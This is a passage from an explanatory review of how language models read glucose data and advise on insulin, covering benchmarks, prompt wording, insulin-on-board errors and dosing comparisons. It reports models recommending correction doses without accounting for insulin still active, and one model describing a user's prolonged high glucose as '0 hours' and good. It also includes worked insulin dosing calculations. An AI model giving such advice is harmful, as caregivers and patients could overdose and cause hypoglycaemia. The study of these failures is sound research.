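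If glucose had fallen by about 10 again, the last reading would have been 130, but it was 144. That gap of 14 is about two standard deviations of a single difference between readings. The earlier drops were also shrinking, from 14 to 11. The fall may well be ending, but one reading is weak evidence that it has reversed.

If the sensor lags by ten minutes and blood glucose is still falling, the current value is nearer 137 than 144. But if glucose has started to rise, it did so about ten minutes before the sensor showed it. A careful answer would report both the fall and the uptick, and recommend waiting for another reading or two before adding insulin.

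### Questions about a day of readings

The largest test of whether models can read glucose data is *DM-Bench* (Cardei, Lamp and colleagues, 2025), from Dexcom, a maker of CGMs. It tested eight models on 360,600 questions of the kind that people with diabetes might ask. The most relevant part, "Glucose Math", has 135,000 questions built from nine templates. Each model received one day of glucose data, with 288 readings at five-minute intervals. The data were synthetic because Dexcom could not release real traces.

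One question template covers the lowest, highest and average glucose in a period, such as the last five hours. Another covers when glucose was most stable and whether it ever changed rapidly, which is the closest the test comes to a question about trends. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed. "Grounded" means, among other things, faithful to the person's data.

| Model | All nine templates, accurate | Lowest, highest, average, accurate | Stable and rapid periods, accurate | Stable and rapid periods, grounded |
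|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.0 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.3 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 67.9 | 78.6 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4 | 41.2 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 11.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Scores vary widely between models. GPT-5 got 11.1% on one template, about a specialised measure of glucose swings, and its overall score would be even higher without it. MedGemma, the only one of them built for medicine, came last.

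The figures for rapid changes are less reliable than the others. The researchers computed the correct answers for six templates and allowed an error of 2 mg/dL, but the question about rapid changes had no computed answer. Its results depend on the judgement of the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also graded its own answers. Gemini still marked more than a fifth of GPT-5's answers about stable and rapid periods as failing on groundedness.

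Models got both glucose values and time periods wrong. Some analysed the first five hours of the day when the question was about the last five. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B gave one user's time above range in the first 12 hours of the day as "0 hours" and described this as good. The user had been above range for 58.62% of that time, with readings as high as 288 mg/dL (16.0 mmol/L). Models also misquoted glucose values in a test of pump settings, described later.

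Models can make errors about time even when they do no arithmetic. In *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami and colleagues, 2026), code did the calculations, so the model only had to interpret the question and choose a function. The best of six models reached 94% accuracy on questions built from templates and 88% on ambiguous questions from real users. Most of the remaining errors came from misjudging what the user wanted or which period they meant. Models also make errors about time outside medicine. In an example from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how models describe data series, a model wrote that an index had "increased steadily" although it had dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. The model also put the peak and the dip in the wrong years.

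Earlier tests were much smaller. According to Cardei and colleagues, Healey and Kohane's 2024 benchmark, LLM-CGM, used five real and five synthetic patients. Cui and colleagues say that this benchmark and the 14-day study described earlier showed that GPT-4 often misapplied diabetes calculations and failed to recognise patterns. Their summary is harsher than the 14-day study's own results, which were mostly good. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

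### Describing the past and predicting the next half hour

An insulin dose depends on where glucose is heading, and a model can misjudge this even when it summarises yesterday's glucose correctly. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 16 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 from early 2026. The benchmark has 110 tasks covering many kinds of health data. The models wrote Python code to open and analyse the data file, instead of reading the numbers in the prompt.

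A perfect score on these glucose tasks is 1. The simple baseline for filling gaps and forecasting is a flat line at the average of the readings supplied.

| Glucose task | Range across 16 models | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate time below and above range | 0.54–1.00 | None needed |
| Fill a 30-minute gap in a two-hour record | 0.59–0.99 | 0.71 |
| Find when a meal began in a two-hour record | 0.59–0.83 | 0.71 |
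| Predict the next 30 minutes from the hour before a meal | 0.41–0.66 | 0.67 |
| The same prediction, with information about the meal | 0.30–0.61 | 0.66 |

Twelve of the 16 models scored at least 0.95 on the time calculation, and 15 scored at least 0.93 on filling the gap, which a model can do by drawing a line between the readings on either side. Every model did worse than the flat line at prediction, where it has only earlier readings to work from. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 0.66. Only GLM 4.7 beat the baseline at finding the start of a meal, which requires connecting a change in glucose to its cause.

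The forecasting result needs some care because the half hour to be predicted begins with a meal, and the earlier glucose readings don't show how much the person is about to eat. Li and colleagues also rescaled the values before scoring, so a score of 0.50 can't be converted into an error in mg/dL. But the models still forecast poorly when they were told about the meal, and the code they wrote suggests why. Across forecasting and gap-filling tasks, they mostly fitted a simple curve, drew a straight line or copied an earlier stretch of data. In one glucose example, the fitted curve drifted well away from the actual readings.

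In the worked example above, a straight line summarizes the past 75 minutes reasonably well. Extending it for another two hours would predict 64 mg/dL whether or not the person had eaten or the insulin had worn off, so a forecast has to account for food and insulin as well as the slope.

### The same readings in different words

Apicella, Arpaia and colleagues (2026), in *It's All in the Way You Say It*, tested whether the wording of glucose data changes a model's prediction. They used records from 11 people with type 1 diabetes and gave the models one hour of CGM readings taken after a meal. The models had to predict whether glucose would go above 180 mg/dL or below 70 mg/dL within the next 30, 60 or 90 minutes. A high or low counted if at least two readings in a row were beyond the limit.

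The researchers presented the data in three formats. The raw format listed the 12 readings and repeated the current one. The structured format replaced the list with labelled figures, such as the average, the slope and the most recent change. The narrative format put the same figures into sentences.

The four models were small and date from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Apicella and colleagues scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1, with values near zero meaning no useful prediction. This measure suits rare events such as lows, because a model that always answers "no" gets no credit for being right most of the time. These are the results for 30 minutes ahead, with no worked examples in the prompt and no data besides glucose:

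| Event and format | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, raw | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.367 |
| High, structured | 0.376 | 0.357 | 0.270 | 0.372 |
| High, narrative | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.314 |
| Low, raw | 0.341 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.421 |
| Low, structured | 0.458 | Same answer every time | Same answer every time | −0.002 |
| Low, narrative | 0.132 | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.377 |

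The structured and narrative formats contain identical information, so any difference in the models' predictions comes from the wording. Gemma 2 predicted lows far better from labelled figures than from sentences. Qwen2.5 did better with sentences, and its predictions from labelled figures were worthless. No format was best for every model, so a developer who has tested a prompt on one model cannot safely move it to another.

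When Apicella and colleagues gave language models six solved examples from the same patient, the best model scored 0.568 for predicting lows within 30 minutes, compared with 0.383 for the best conventional program trained on each patient's data. For highs, the conventional program scored higher, 0.570 to 0.487. These figures are the best results on the test data, chosen afterwards from many combinations of model and format, so someone who had to choose a combination in advance would probably do worse.

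The researchers also asked the models to predict glucose values instead of answering yes or no. The best language model had a typical error of 15.5 mg/dL when predicting the lowest glucose in the next 30 minutes from raw readings, compared with 13.8 mg/dL for a conventional neural network. For the highest glucose in the next 90 minutes, the errors were 46.8 and 37.6 mg/dL, respectively. At a correction factor of 50, meaning one unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 50 mg/dL, an error of 47 mg/dL corresponds to about one unit.

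### Possible causes

A common explanation is that language models process numbers as text. Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into fragments and may split a number in the middle. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), a paper on motion sensors, cites earlier findings that this splitting makes models worse at judging the relative size of numbers. *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a workaround that rescales every value to a whole number from 00 to 99 and gives each digit its own fragment.

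None of the glucose tests changed only the tokeniser, so tokenisation remains untested as an explanation here. It also fits some results poorly. Splitting causes most trouble with decimals and long numbers, while most CGM readings are whole numbers of two or three digits. Li and colleagues suggest that tokenisation may explain poor results on glucose and heart signals, but their models analysed the data with code. When the researchers put the readings directly into the prompt, glucose forecast scores rose from 0.49 to 0.55 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 0.41 to 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick. If reading numbers as text were the main problem, the scores should have fallen.

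Long records may also contribute to misreadings. *LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment in Type 2 Diabetes with Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports that, in some cases, untuned language models asked for a glucose forecast mostly wrote explanations of glucose levels instead. Given three examples, they mostly repeated the same trend. The paper attributes this to excessively long text. In *HEARTS*, scores also fell as records grew longer, but it compared different tasks, and the longer records often came from harder kinds of signal. Length can't be the whole cause, because the models in the wording study were erratic with only 12 readings.

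Demanding an immediate answer could also make models less accurate. Apicella and colleagues told models to answer yes or no in at most 20 tokens, or fragments of text, which left no room for reasoning. They did not test a version with written reasoning for comparison. Cardei and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions about a month of data, and its accuracy rose steadily as it was allowed to reason for longer. That supports the explanation, although the questions were about habits and glucose over weeks. In the Oxford study, however, Qwen2.5 models often gave too much insulin when they reasoned first, so the evidence on dosing points the other way.

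Giving a model a method may matter more than giving it room to think. On the *HEARTS* tasks that involve measuring something in a signal, models averaged 0.90 when the instructions set out the steps and 0.59 when they stated only the result wanted. For example, "Fit a line to the last six readings and report the slope" sets out the steps, while "assess the trend" states only the result wanted.

### Do labels and ready-made slopes help?

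If models calculate trends unreliably, one remedy is to calculate the trend for them, and the wording study partly supports this. When predicting highs within 30 minutes, three of the four models did better with the structured format, which includes a slope, than with raw readings, although Qwen2.5 gained almost nothing. For lows, only Gemma 2 improved, and the other three became useless.

This does not show whether the slope itself helped, because the structured format also added about a dozen other figures and removed the original readings. It also listed the slope alongside the most recent change. For the record in the worked example, the prompt would contain −10 and +4 a few lines apart, and the answer would still depend on which one the model used. The study also did not test adding a plain label such as "falling" to otherwise identical prompts. Such a label would at least need to include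 the window it covers, and it would not distinguish a fall of 3.5 per step from one of 12.5.

Showing the model a plot doesn't easily solve the problem either. When Cardei and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same glucose data as a table and as a graph, it was more accurate with the table.

Adding other kinds of information had no consistent effect. Apicella and colleagues added insulin on board, carbohydrate still being absorbed, time since the last meal and recent exercise to some prompts. For lows within 30 minutes, with solved examples and labelled figures in the prompt, these additions raised Qwen2.5's score from 0.305 to 0.568 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.289 to 0.089. Including insulin on board in the prompt therefore did not ensure that a model used it well.

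## Why do models leave out insulin that is still working?

A model can read the glucose trend correctly and still recommend too much insulin, because part of an earlier dose may not have acted yet.

### A second correction, one hour later

Suppose a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL, their target is 120 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. They took 2 U an hour ago, and their insulin acts for four hours. A model that considers only the current reading calculates a dose of (220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2 U. But by the straight-line estimate, 2 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.5 U of the earlier dose has yet to act. If the person takes another 2 U, the combined 3.5 U will lower their glucose by 175 mg/dL to 45 mg/dL, which is dangerous hypoglycaemia. Subtracting the 1.5 U of insulin on board gives a new dose of 0.5 U, and glucose ends at 120 mg/dL.

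The overdose doesn't look like one for some time:

| Hours after the second dose | Glucose after 2 U (mg/dL) | Insulin still active | Glucose after 0.5 U (mg/dL) | Insulin still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 3.5 U | 220 | 2.0 U |
| 1 | 170 | 2.5 U | 189 | 1.4 U |
| 2 | 120 | 1.5 U | 158 | 0.8 U |
| 3 | 70 | 0.5 U | 126 | 0.1 U |
| 4 | 45 | 0 U | 120 | 0 U |

Two hours after the larger dose, the person's glucose is on target and the advice seems to have been good. Glucose falls below 54 mg/dL about an hour and 40 minutes after that, when someone who took the correction at bedtime may be asleep. If the person had asked again one hour after the dose, when glucose was 170 mg/dL, the same formula would have added another 1 U.

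The example leaves out food. A correction factor of 50 fits someone who uses 36 U a day, for whom one unit covers about 14 grams of carbohydrate by the 500 rule. If about 21 grams from a recent meal were still to be absorbed, they would use up the 1.5 U on board, and the second 2 U would be the right dose. The example also assumes that the sensor is accurate, background insulin holds glucose steady and insulin acts linearly.

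The four-hour duration is an assumption too. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* gives a range of two to eight hours. With a two-hour setting, the calculation gives 1 U on board and a recommended dose of 1 U. If the insulin really lasted eight hours, that dose would bring glucose to about 83 mg/dL, which is lower than intended but not hypoglycaemia. In this example, even a badly wrong estimate of insulin on board is much safer than no estimate. The three-hour waiting rule for hospital patients would prevent a second dose, and the first dose alone would bring glucose to 145 mg/dL.

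### What models tell caregivers about a high reading

A worried parent may give a chatbot only the glucose reading. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (November 2026), Healey, Lee and colleagues tested what models advise in that situation.

In each baseline prompt, a caregiver of a child with type 1 diabetes gave the child's current glucose and asked what to do immediately. The researchers combined six glucose values, from 250 to 400 mg/dL (13.9 to 22.2 mmol/L), with 20 descriptions of a child aged 2 to 17, which made 120 prompts. They then added each of four phrases about insulin timing, meal timing or type of treatment to every baseline prompt, which made 480 more prompts and 600 in total. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 600 through the programming interfaces that software developers use. The consumer chat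 versions of Claude and ChatGPT both answered the same 50 baseline prompts, chosen at random.

Healey and colleagues counted a "potential safety failure" when a response recommended an immediate correction dose without adequately warning about insulin already on board. A warning against giving another dose too soon afterward did not count as adequate, because it concerns the next dose and not the one the caregiver is about to give. In the stacking example, the second injection would cause the low before that warning applied.

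Another model, GPT-5.5, classified each response by whether it recommended insulin now, whether it warned about stacking, and whether the warning concerned insulin that might already be active. A human checked 200 responses, including all 100 from the chat products. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.94 for whether a response was a failure and 0.74 for whether a warning was adequate.

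| Prompt | Who answered | Potential safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Claude Opus 5.5, programming interface | 34.2% |
| Baseline | Claude, chat product | 58% |
| Baseline | ChatGPT, chat product | 98% |
| Basal-bolus treatment stated | All four models, programming interfaces | 38.3% at most |
| Recent insulin dose or meal stated | All four models, programming interfaces | Very rare |

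Each chat percentage is based on only 50 responses, so the true figure for Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. ChatGPT failed in 49 of 50 responses, and chance can't explain the difference between its result and Opus 5.5's.

Models gave more adequate warnings when told that the child was on basal-bolus treatment. Healey and colleagues point out that people on this treatment generally lack the insulin-on-board calculation built into pumps, so a warning matters more to them. But a pump doesn't fully protect a child, because a caregiver who uses a dose suggested by a chatbot may bypass that calculation.

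The models were less likely to recommend an immediate correction when the prompt mentioned a recent dose or meal, so they could use this information when they had it. Earlier insulin was just as relevant in the baseline prompts, since a child with a reading of 310 mg/dL may well have eaten and had insulin in the past few hours. Yet the models often advised a dose without asking about the last one or explaining why it mattered. This is a safety problem because the worst advice went to caregivers who don't know to mention the last dose. Those who do mention it probably already suspect that it is important.

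Advising against more insulin is also simpler than working out how much is still active. The measure counts only one kind of mistake, so a model that never recommended insulin would have no failures, even if a child needed a dose. Readings of 250 to 400 mg/dL can accompany ketoacidosis, and Healey and colleagues say that models' ability to recognise this emergency needs separate tests.

The harm is only potential, because advice to correct now can harm a child who had insulin an hour ago but may be right for one whose last dose was five hours ago. The prompts were also artificial, and real caregivers may phrase their questions differently, upload glucose and insulin logs, or decide not to follow the advice. Many children have a care plan that limits how often they can have a correction, but the study did not test whether caregivers would apply that limit. The 98% failure rate therefore means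 that ChatGPT's advice was nearly always incomplete, but the rate of actual harm is unknown.

### Lacking a fact and failing to ask for it

A model can't subtract an insulin dose that is missing from its input, but it can request that information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested this ability separately from the ability to answer. They built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, none of which a model could solve from the information given. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could request one piece of information per turn and had to decide when they had enough.

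On logic problems with missing information, the models judged that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two values were missing, they guessed too few more than four times as often as too many. No model identified the right pair in more than 40% of problems, and with three missing values the best result was below 20%. Telling the models how many values to look for helped only modestly. They answered correctly once the researchers supplied all the missing values, so on these problems they had trouble collecting the information rather than reasoning from it.

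If a caregiver gives only the current glucose, calculating a correction that accounts for earlier insulin requires five more values: the target, the correction factor, the size and time of the last dose, and the duration of insulin action. Any food still being absorbed matters too. A care plan may supply some of this information. But if a model's follow-up questions cover only the target and correction factor, the answers will be enough to calculate 2 U in the stacking example, and the calculation will look complete even though it leaves out insulin that is still working.

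Models may answer too soon because guessing often works. Huang and colleagues report that, in an earlier medical test called MediQ, a 30-billion-parameter model chose the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases using only the incomplete opening information. *MedClarify* (2026), which describes a system for asking follow-up questions during diagnosis, found that missing key information raised models' diagnostic errors by up to 10–15 percentage points. A test that scores only the final answer will often reward a model that never asks for more information. In insulin dosing, leaving out insulin on board does not change the calculated dose when there is none, so many test questions could fail to reveal the mistake.

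Current models also differ in how readily they request more information. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested three models on 200 cases, made by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. The models could give a diagnosis, request one more item of evidence or refer the patient to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 cases.

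Qwen 3.8 27B responded with a request for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and in half of cases when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases at both 75% and 100% of the evidence. GPT 5.6 Terra referred patients to a clinician more often than Gemini did. The models had no indication of how much of the evidence they had, so some unnecessary requests were reasonable. Even so, the frequency of requests depended heavily on the model and not just on what was missing, which is consistent with the wide range of failure rates in the caregiver study.

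Asking more questions is not enough. When Qwen chose which item to reveal, it then gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases, compared with 57% when the researchers revealed an item at random. That difference was statistically inconclusive, and Yang and Wu found less sign of an effect on whether the diagnoses were correct. Asking about insulin helps only if the model asks for the right information and the answer changes the dose.

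Models may also give a general warning instead of asking for missing information. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports that models often fail to notice when patient information is missing and give a generic answer, or several possible answers with caveats. "Watch for low blood sugar" is sensible advice after any insulin dose, but it doesn't prompt a caregiver to check when the last injection was, and that check could prevent the low.

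### When the earlier doses are in the prompt

Missing history can explain the baseline failures in the caregiver study, but not those in the Oxford study. Luo and Zhu gave their models up to four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, along with advice about insulin stacking. Yet neither of the two responses about the child at 06:45 accounted for the insulin already given.

The child's printed record listed four separate insulin doses. To estimate the insulin on board, a model had to work out how long ago each was given, calculate how much of it was still active and add up the amounts.

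Experiments with other dosing software suggest that an estimate of the insulin still in the blood may be easier to use than a list of past doses. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) compares agents that learned to give insulin in a simulator. An agent with no information about the lasting effects of earlier doses settled on a constant low dose. Another used the insulin history and mostly gave new doses sparingly, but it often overdosed when glucose rose around meals. A third received an estimate of the insulin still in the blood and learned when to give no more, although it always chose the smallest available dose. The paper describes these patterns from example runs, and the agents were not language models.

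Language models can also do well when they have this estimate. In the simulator study *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (November 2026) gave five recent models information that included insulin still acting. All five scored slightly better on avoiding hypoglycaemia than OpenAPS, an open-source dosing program (96.7 to 97.9 out of 100, against 96.5), but four of them kept glucose in the study's target range for less time than OpenAPS did. The study did not compare the models with and without the estimate, so the estimate's effect is unknown.

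But supplying facts doesn't always correct the advice. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined 3,591 responses from seven models to questions about wound care. When the models had only the conversation, an average of 68% of responses contained an error. Adding details of the procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding the patient's postoperative handout reduced it to 55%. The procedural details also seemed to make more answers premature. In the study of prompt wording, adding information about insulin on board to glucose prompts also had mixed results.

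Luo and Zhu blame the answer format, and the caregiver study also helps to test that explanation, because an open question about what to do next does not require a dose as the answer. A model could have asked when the child last had insulin, and how much. Many responses recommended insulin anyway, so models can make this mistake without a strict answer format. The format may still have made the mistake worse in the Oxford study, where the model had nobody to ask.

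### How long ago was the last dose?

A model that knows about the earlier dose also needs to know how much time has passed. Suppose someone tells a chatbot at 6 pm that they have just taken 2 U, then returns to the same conversation to report a reading of 220 mg/dL. With the settings from the stacking example, the right correction is 0.5 U if they return at 7 pm and 2 U if they return at 10 pm. If the messages have no timestamps, the model receives the same text in both cases.

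Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar problem outside medicine in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an assistant had already looked something up, such as a price or a booking, and varied the time before the user's next question. Human judges decided whether the assistant should rely on the earlier information or check again. The researchers scored the models by how often they agreed with clear human preferences. Random guessing would score 50%.

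Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Prompts about elapsed time did little to help most models, although further training showed more promise. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and deciding whether to check a price again differs from estimating how much insulin is left from a dose. Still, the result suggests that a model may not account for the time even when each message includes it.

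*Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would recommend an action only if there was still time for it. The models that failed recommended the action every time, even when it was too late. A model that recommends correction insulin for every high glucose reading makes the reverse mistake, because it may recommend a dose too soon after the last one.

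Poor handling of time is a weak explanation for the caregiver results, though, because the baseline prompts did not say when the child last had insulin, and failures became very rare when the prompt mentioned a recent dose. Timing errors may matter more when the last dose was neither very recent nor old. In the stacking example, a 2 U dose from three hours ago leaves 0.5 U active, so the right correction is 1.5 U. Giving no insulin would be too cautious, and giving the full 2 U would be slightly too much. Prompts that differed only in the hours since the last dose would show whether a model reduces the correction by the right amount or just gives a cautious answer when it sees the word "recent".

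### Networks that learned the wrong effect of insulin

The language models in the caregiver study responded sensibly to a recent dose once they were given that information. A glucose-prediction network can fail in a more basic way, by learning the wrong effect of insulin from its data. Emerson and colleagues found this fault in 2023 in a neural network that predicted glucose five minutes ahead.

Researchers trained a neural network to predict glucose, using about 1.6 million records from 18 people who used automated insulin delivery at home. Its errors were typically small, with a median 1.9 mg/dL lower than that of a simpler network with built-in rules about insulin and food, and 3.5 mg/dL lower than that of a standard mathematical simulator. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a prediction. By this estimate, insulin raised the network's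 glucose predictions overall during the four hours after a dose. Carbohydrate lowered them at some points, most clearly about 50 and 95 minutes after eating.

The likely cause is that people take insulin when they eat, and often record both together. The correlation between insulin doses and carbohydrate in the data was 0.32. Food usually acts first, so glucose rises soon after the recorded dose, and the network attributed part of that rise to the insulin. By the time glucose falls, the meal is also an hour or more in the past, and the network attributed part of the fall to the food. Missing records made this worse, because people often eat sugar to treat low glucose without recording it, so the rise that follows has no recorded meal to explain it.

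Emerson and colleagues tried to fix the problem by removing days with unusual carbohydrate intake and, separately, by adding likely unrecorded meals. With either repair, the network correctly predicted that insulin would lower glucose over the first three hours, except for a false rise five minutes after a dose. But removing days further distorted the effect of carbohydrate, and after meals were added, insulin still appeared to raise glucose in the fourth hour. The exact estimates should be treated with some caution because SHAP assumes that inputs vary independently, and insulin and food do not. The researchers also removed the network's insulin-on-board and active-carbohydrate inputs for this analysis.

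The two faults need different remedies. A language model that lacks the record of an earlier dose has to be given it or request it. The prediction network already had the doses, and training it on more records of the same kind would repeat the misleading link between insulin and food. It needs better records or built-in limits on what it can learn about insulin. Its average error was low despite this fault, so anyone who used such a network to check a chatbot's dose could see a forecast that looked accurate but wrongly showed insulin raising glucose.

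## Do models overestimate how much insulin a person needs?

In the Oxford study, one small model estimated a nine-year-old's daily insulin requirement at 99.6 U, and the Qwen2.5 models often gave more insulin when they reasoned step by step. Results from tests on real patients' records are more mixed. ChatGPT has suggested higher starting doses than clinicians, but models also tend to recommend doses that suit a typical patient, which are too high for some people and too low for others.

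### Starting doses in gestational diabetes

Gestational diabetes is diabetes that first appears in pregnancy. High glucose in the mother can make the baby grow too large, and some women need insulin to prevent this. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, compared ChatGPT's doses with the doses clinicians had prescribed for 60 patients with the condition. Their conference abstract, from the University of Utah, does not name the version of ChatGPT.

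The researchers gave ChatGPT each patient's weight, stage of pregnancy and glucose readings from past records, and asked it for a first insulin regimen. They then entered later readings and the current doses, and asked it to adjust the regimen as appropriate.

| Comparison | Average difference in total daily insulin (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's first dose minus the clinicians' first dose | 13.3 U (7.7 to 18.9) |
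| The same, for patients starting in the second trimester | 23.7 U |
| The same, for patients starting in the third trimester | 10.1 U |
| The clinicians' own increase over the next two to three weeks | 10.9 U (7.4 to 14.4) |
| ChatGPT's first dose minus the clinicians' later dose | 2.2 U (−3.2 to 7.7) |
| ChatGPT's later dose minus the clinicians' later dose | 1.6 U (−0.2 to 3.4) |

ChatGPT's average starting dose was much higher than the clinicians', and within three weeks the clinicians' average had nearly reached it. But the intervals imply that individual patients differed widely. With 60 patients, an interval of −3.2 to 7.7 U corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 U. If the differences were roughly bell-shaped, ChatGPT would have started about one patient in five at least 20 U above the dose that her clinicians reached two or three weeks later, and about one in seven at least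 20 U below it.

The close match at the later visit is also weaker evidence than it looks. By then ChatGPT had the patients' current doses, which the clinicians had presumably set. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of only about 7 U for that comparison. A model that made small changes to the dose it was given would produce this result even if it could not estimate how much insulin the patient needed.

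The abstract does not explain why ChatGPT started higher. ChatGPT may have used a weight-based formula for full insulin replacement, like the UCSF one. That would give too high a dose for many women with gestational diabetes, because they generally still make some insulin.

### Overdosing or faster titration?

Titration means adjusting a dose in steps until glucose reaches its target. Murphy and colleagues suggest that glucose might reach its target sooner with ChatGPT's doses, which is plausible. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes*, a 2025 review, reports that most patients on insulin get less than the best dose, partly because of slow titration and fear of hypoglycaemia.

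A small randomised trial from Ohio State University also supports adjusting insulin quickly. Wang, Grobman and colleagues (2026), in *A RCT of Patient-Led Insulin Titration*, assigned 56 women with gestational diabetes either to adjust their own long-acting insulin every day or to have a clinician adjust it every week. The women who adjusted their own started at 10 U a night, added 2 U after a fasting reading above 95 mg/dL and subtracted 2 U after one below 70. Their fasting glucose reached normal after an average of 1.8 weeks, compared with 2.5 weeks in the other group. Only 6.5% of their babies were unusually large, compared with 39.3% in the other group, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain because there were so few births.

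This trial supports quick titration but provides little evidence for a high first dose. At 2 U a day, a patient could add 13.3 U within a week, with a new fasting reading before each increase. Someone who starts 13.3 U higher has no such readings to show whether the estimate is wrong before she takes the full dose.

The clinicians' starting doses don't define what is correct either. *The glucose management of gestational diabetes in the UK*, a 2025 survey of hospitals, found that the fastest increase in background insulin ranged from 0.3 to 4 U a day, with 1 U a day the most common. At those rates, adding 13.3 U would take from three days to more than six weeks. The same dose from ChatGPT would therefore look much further ahead of a slow clinic than of a fast one.

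Doses alone cannot show whether ChatGPT recommended too much insulin, because nobody took the doses it recommended. Suppose two pregnant women each start on 20 U from their clinician, when ChatGPT would have given 33 U, and both are taking 31 U three weeks later. One had high glucose readings from the first day, so she was undertreated for three weeks and would have done better on the larger dose. The other needed only 20 U at first and needed more later because pregnancy makes the body steadily more resistant to insulin. Starting her on 33 U could have caused severe hypoglycaemia. Their dose records are identical, so only their glucose readings could distinguish the two cases.

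A lower dose does not by itself show that patients received too little insulin. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) randomly assigned hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses from endocrinologists or from a dedicated dosing system, which was not a language model. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence based clinical decision systems are safe and effective* (2025), the system's patients received 27.2 U a day and the doctors' patients 30.2 U. The system's patients spent 76.4% of the time in range, against 73.6% for the doctors' patients, and had no more adverse events. The difference in dose was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for what patients were taking at the start.

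Expert ratings are a middle option between comparing doses and measuring outcomes. He, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, trained three small models on outpatient records from a Chinese hospital, and five endocrinologists assessed 300 of the models' recommendations. At least one endocrinologist judged 32 of them potentially risky. The paper's examples of risk are inappropriate escalation and overtreatment, which suggests that the models erred towards too much treatment, but it does not report how many errors went in that direction. Many of the recommendations also concerned tablets or laboratory tests.

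Matching a specialist's dose also does not prove that a model worked out what the patient needed. In one example printed in that study, the best model prescribed 11 U of insulin a day for a 68-year-old man, exactly as his doctor had. But the printed description of the patient gives no glucose reading, weight or earlier dose, so the figure must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from common prescriptions in the training records.

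### Pump settings for three people

In Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding* (April 2026), Tim Street directly tested how much a model's recommendation depends on the patient. He gave five models a week of data from each of three people who use automated insulin pumps. The data included a glucose reading every five minutes and hourly summaries from the pump system. Street asked the models for background insulin rates, a correction factor, a carbohydrate ratio and a duration of insulin action, supported by citations from the data.

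The three people had tuned their own settings, and all had stable glucose control. They needed very different amounts of insulin:

| | Correction factor (mg/dL per unit) | Carbohydrate ratio (grams per unit) |
|---|---|---|
| User of the AAPS system | 91–163 | 21–26 |
| First user of the Trio system | 90–115 | 15 |
| Second user of the Trio system | 45 | 7.5 |
| "Typical" settings, from two models given no data | About 50–60 | About 12.5 |

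Street expected to rank the models but found that most gave similar answers for all three people. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended a correction factor between 49 and 51 mg/dL per unit for each of them. By Street's measure, their actual factors differed by 79. Claude Opus 4.7's recommendations differed by 8, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company, differed by 63. Sonnet therefore responded to the data, while the other four models mostly did not. In 90% of cases, the recommendation was closer to the model's average across the three people than to the person's own settings.

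The most likely explanation is that the models mostly repeated what is usual in the medical text they were trained on. Their recommendations were close to the settings that two of them had described as typical when given no data. Street later noted in Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop* that all five models recommended a duration of insulin action of four or five hours to people who used nine or ten.

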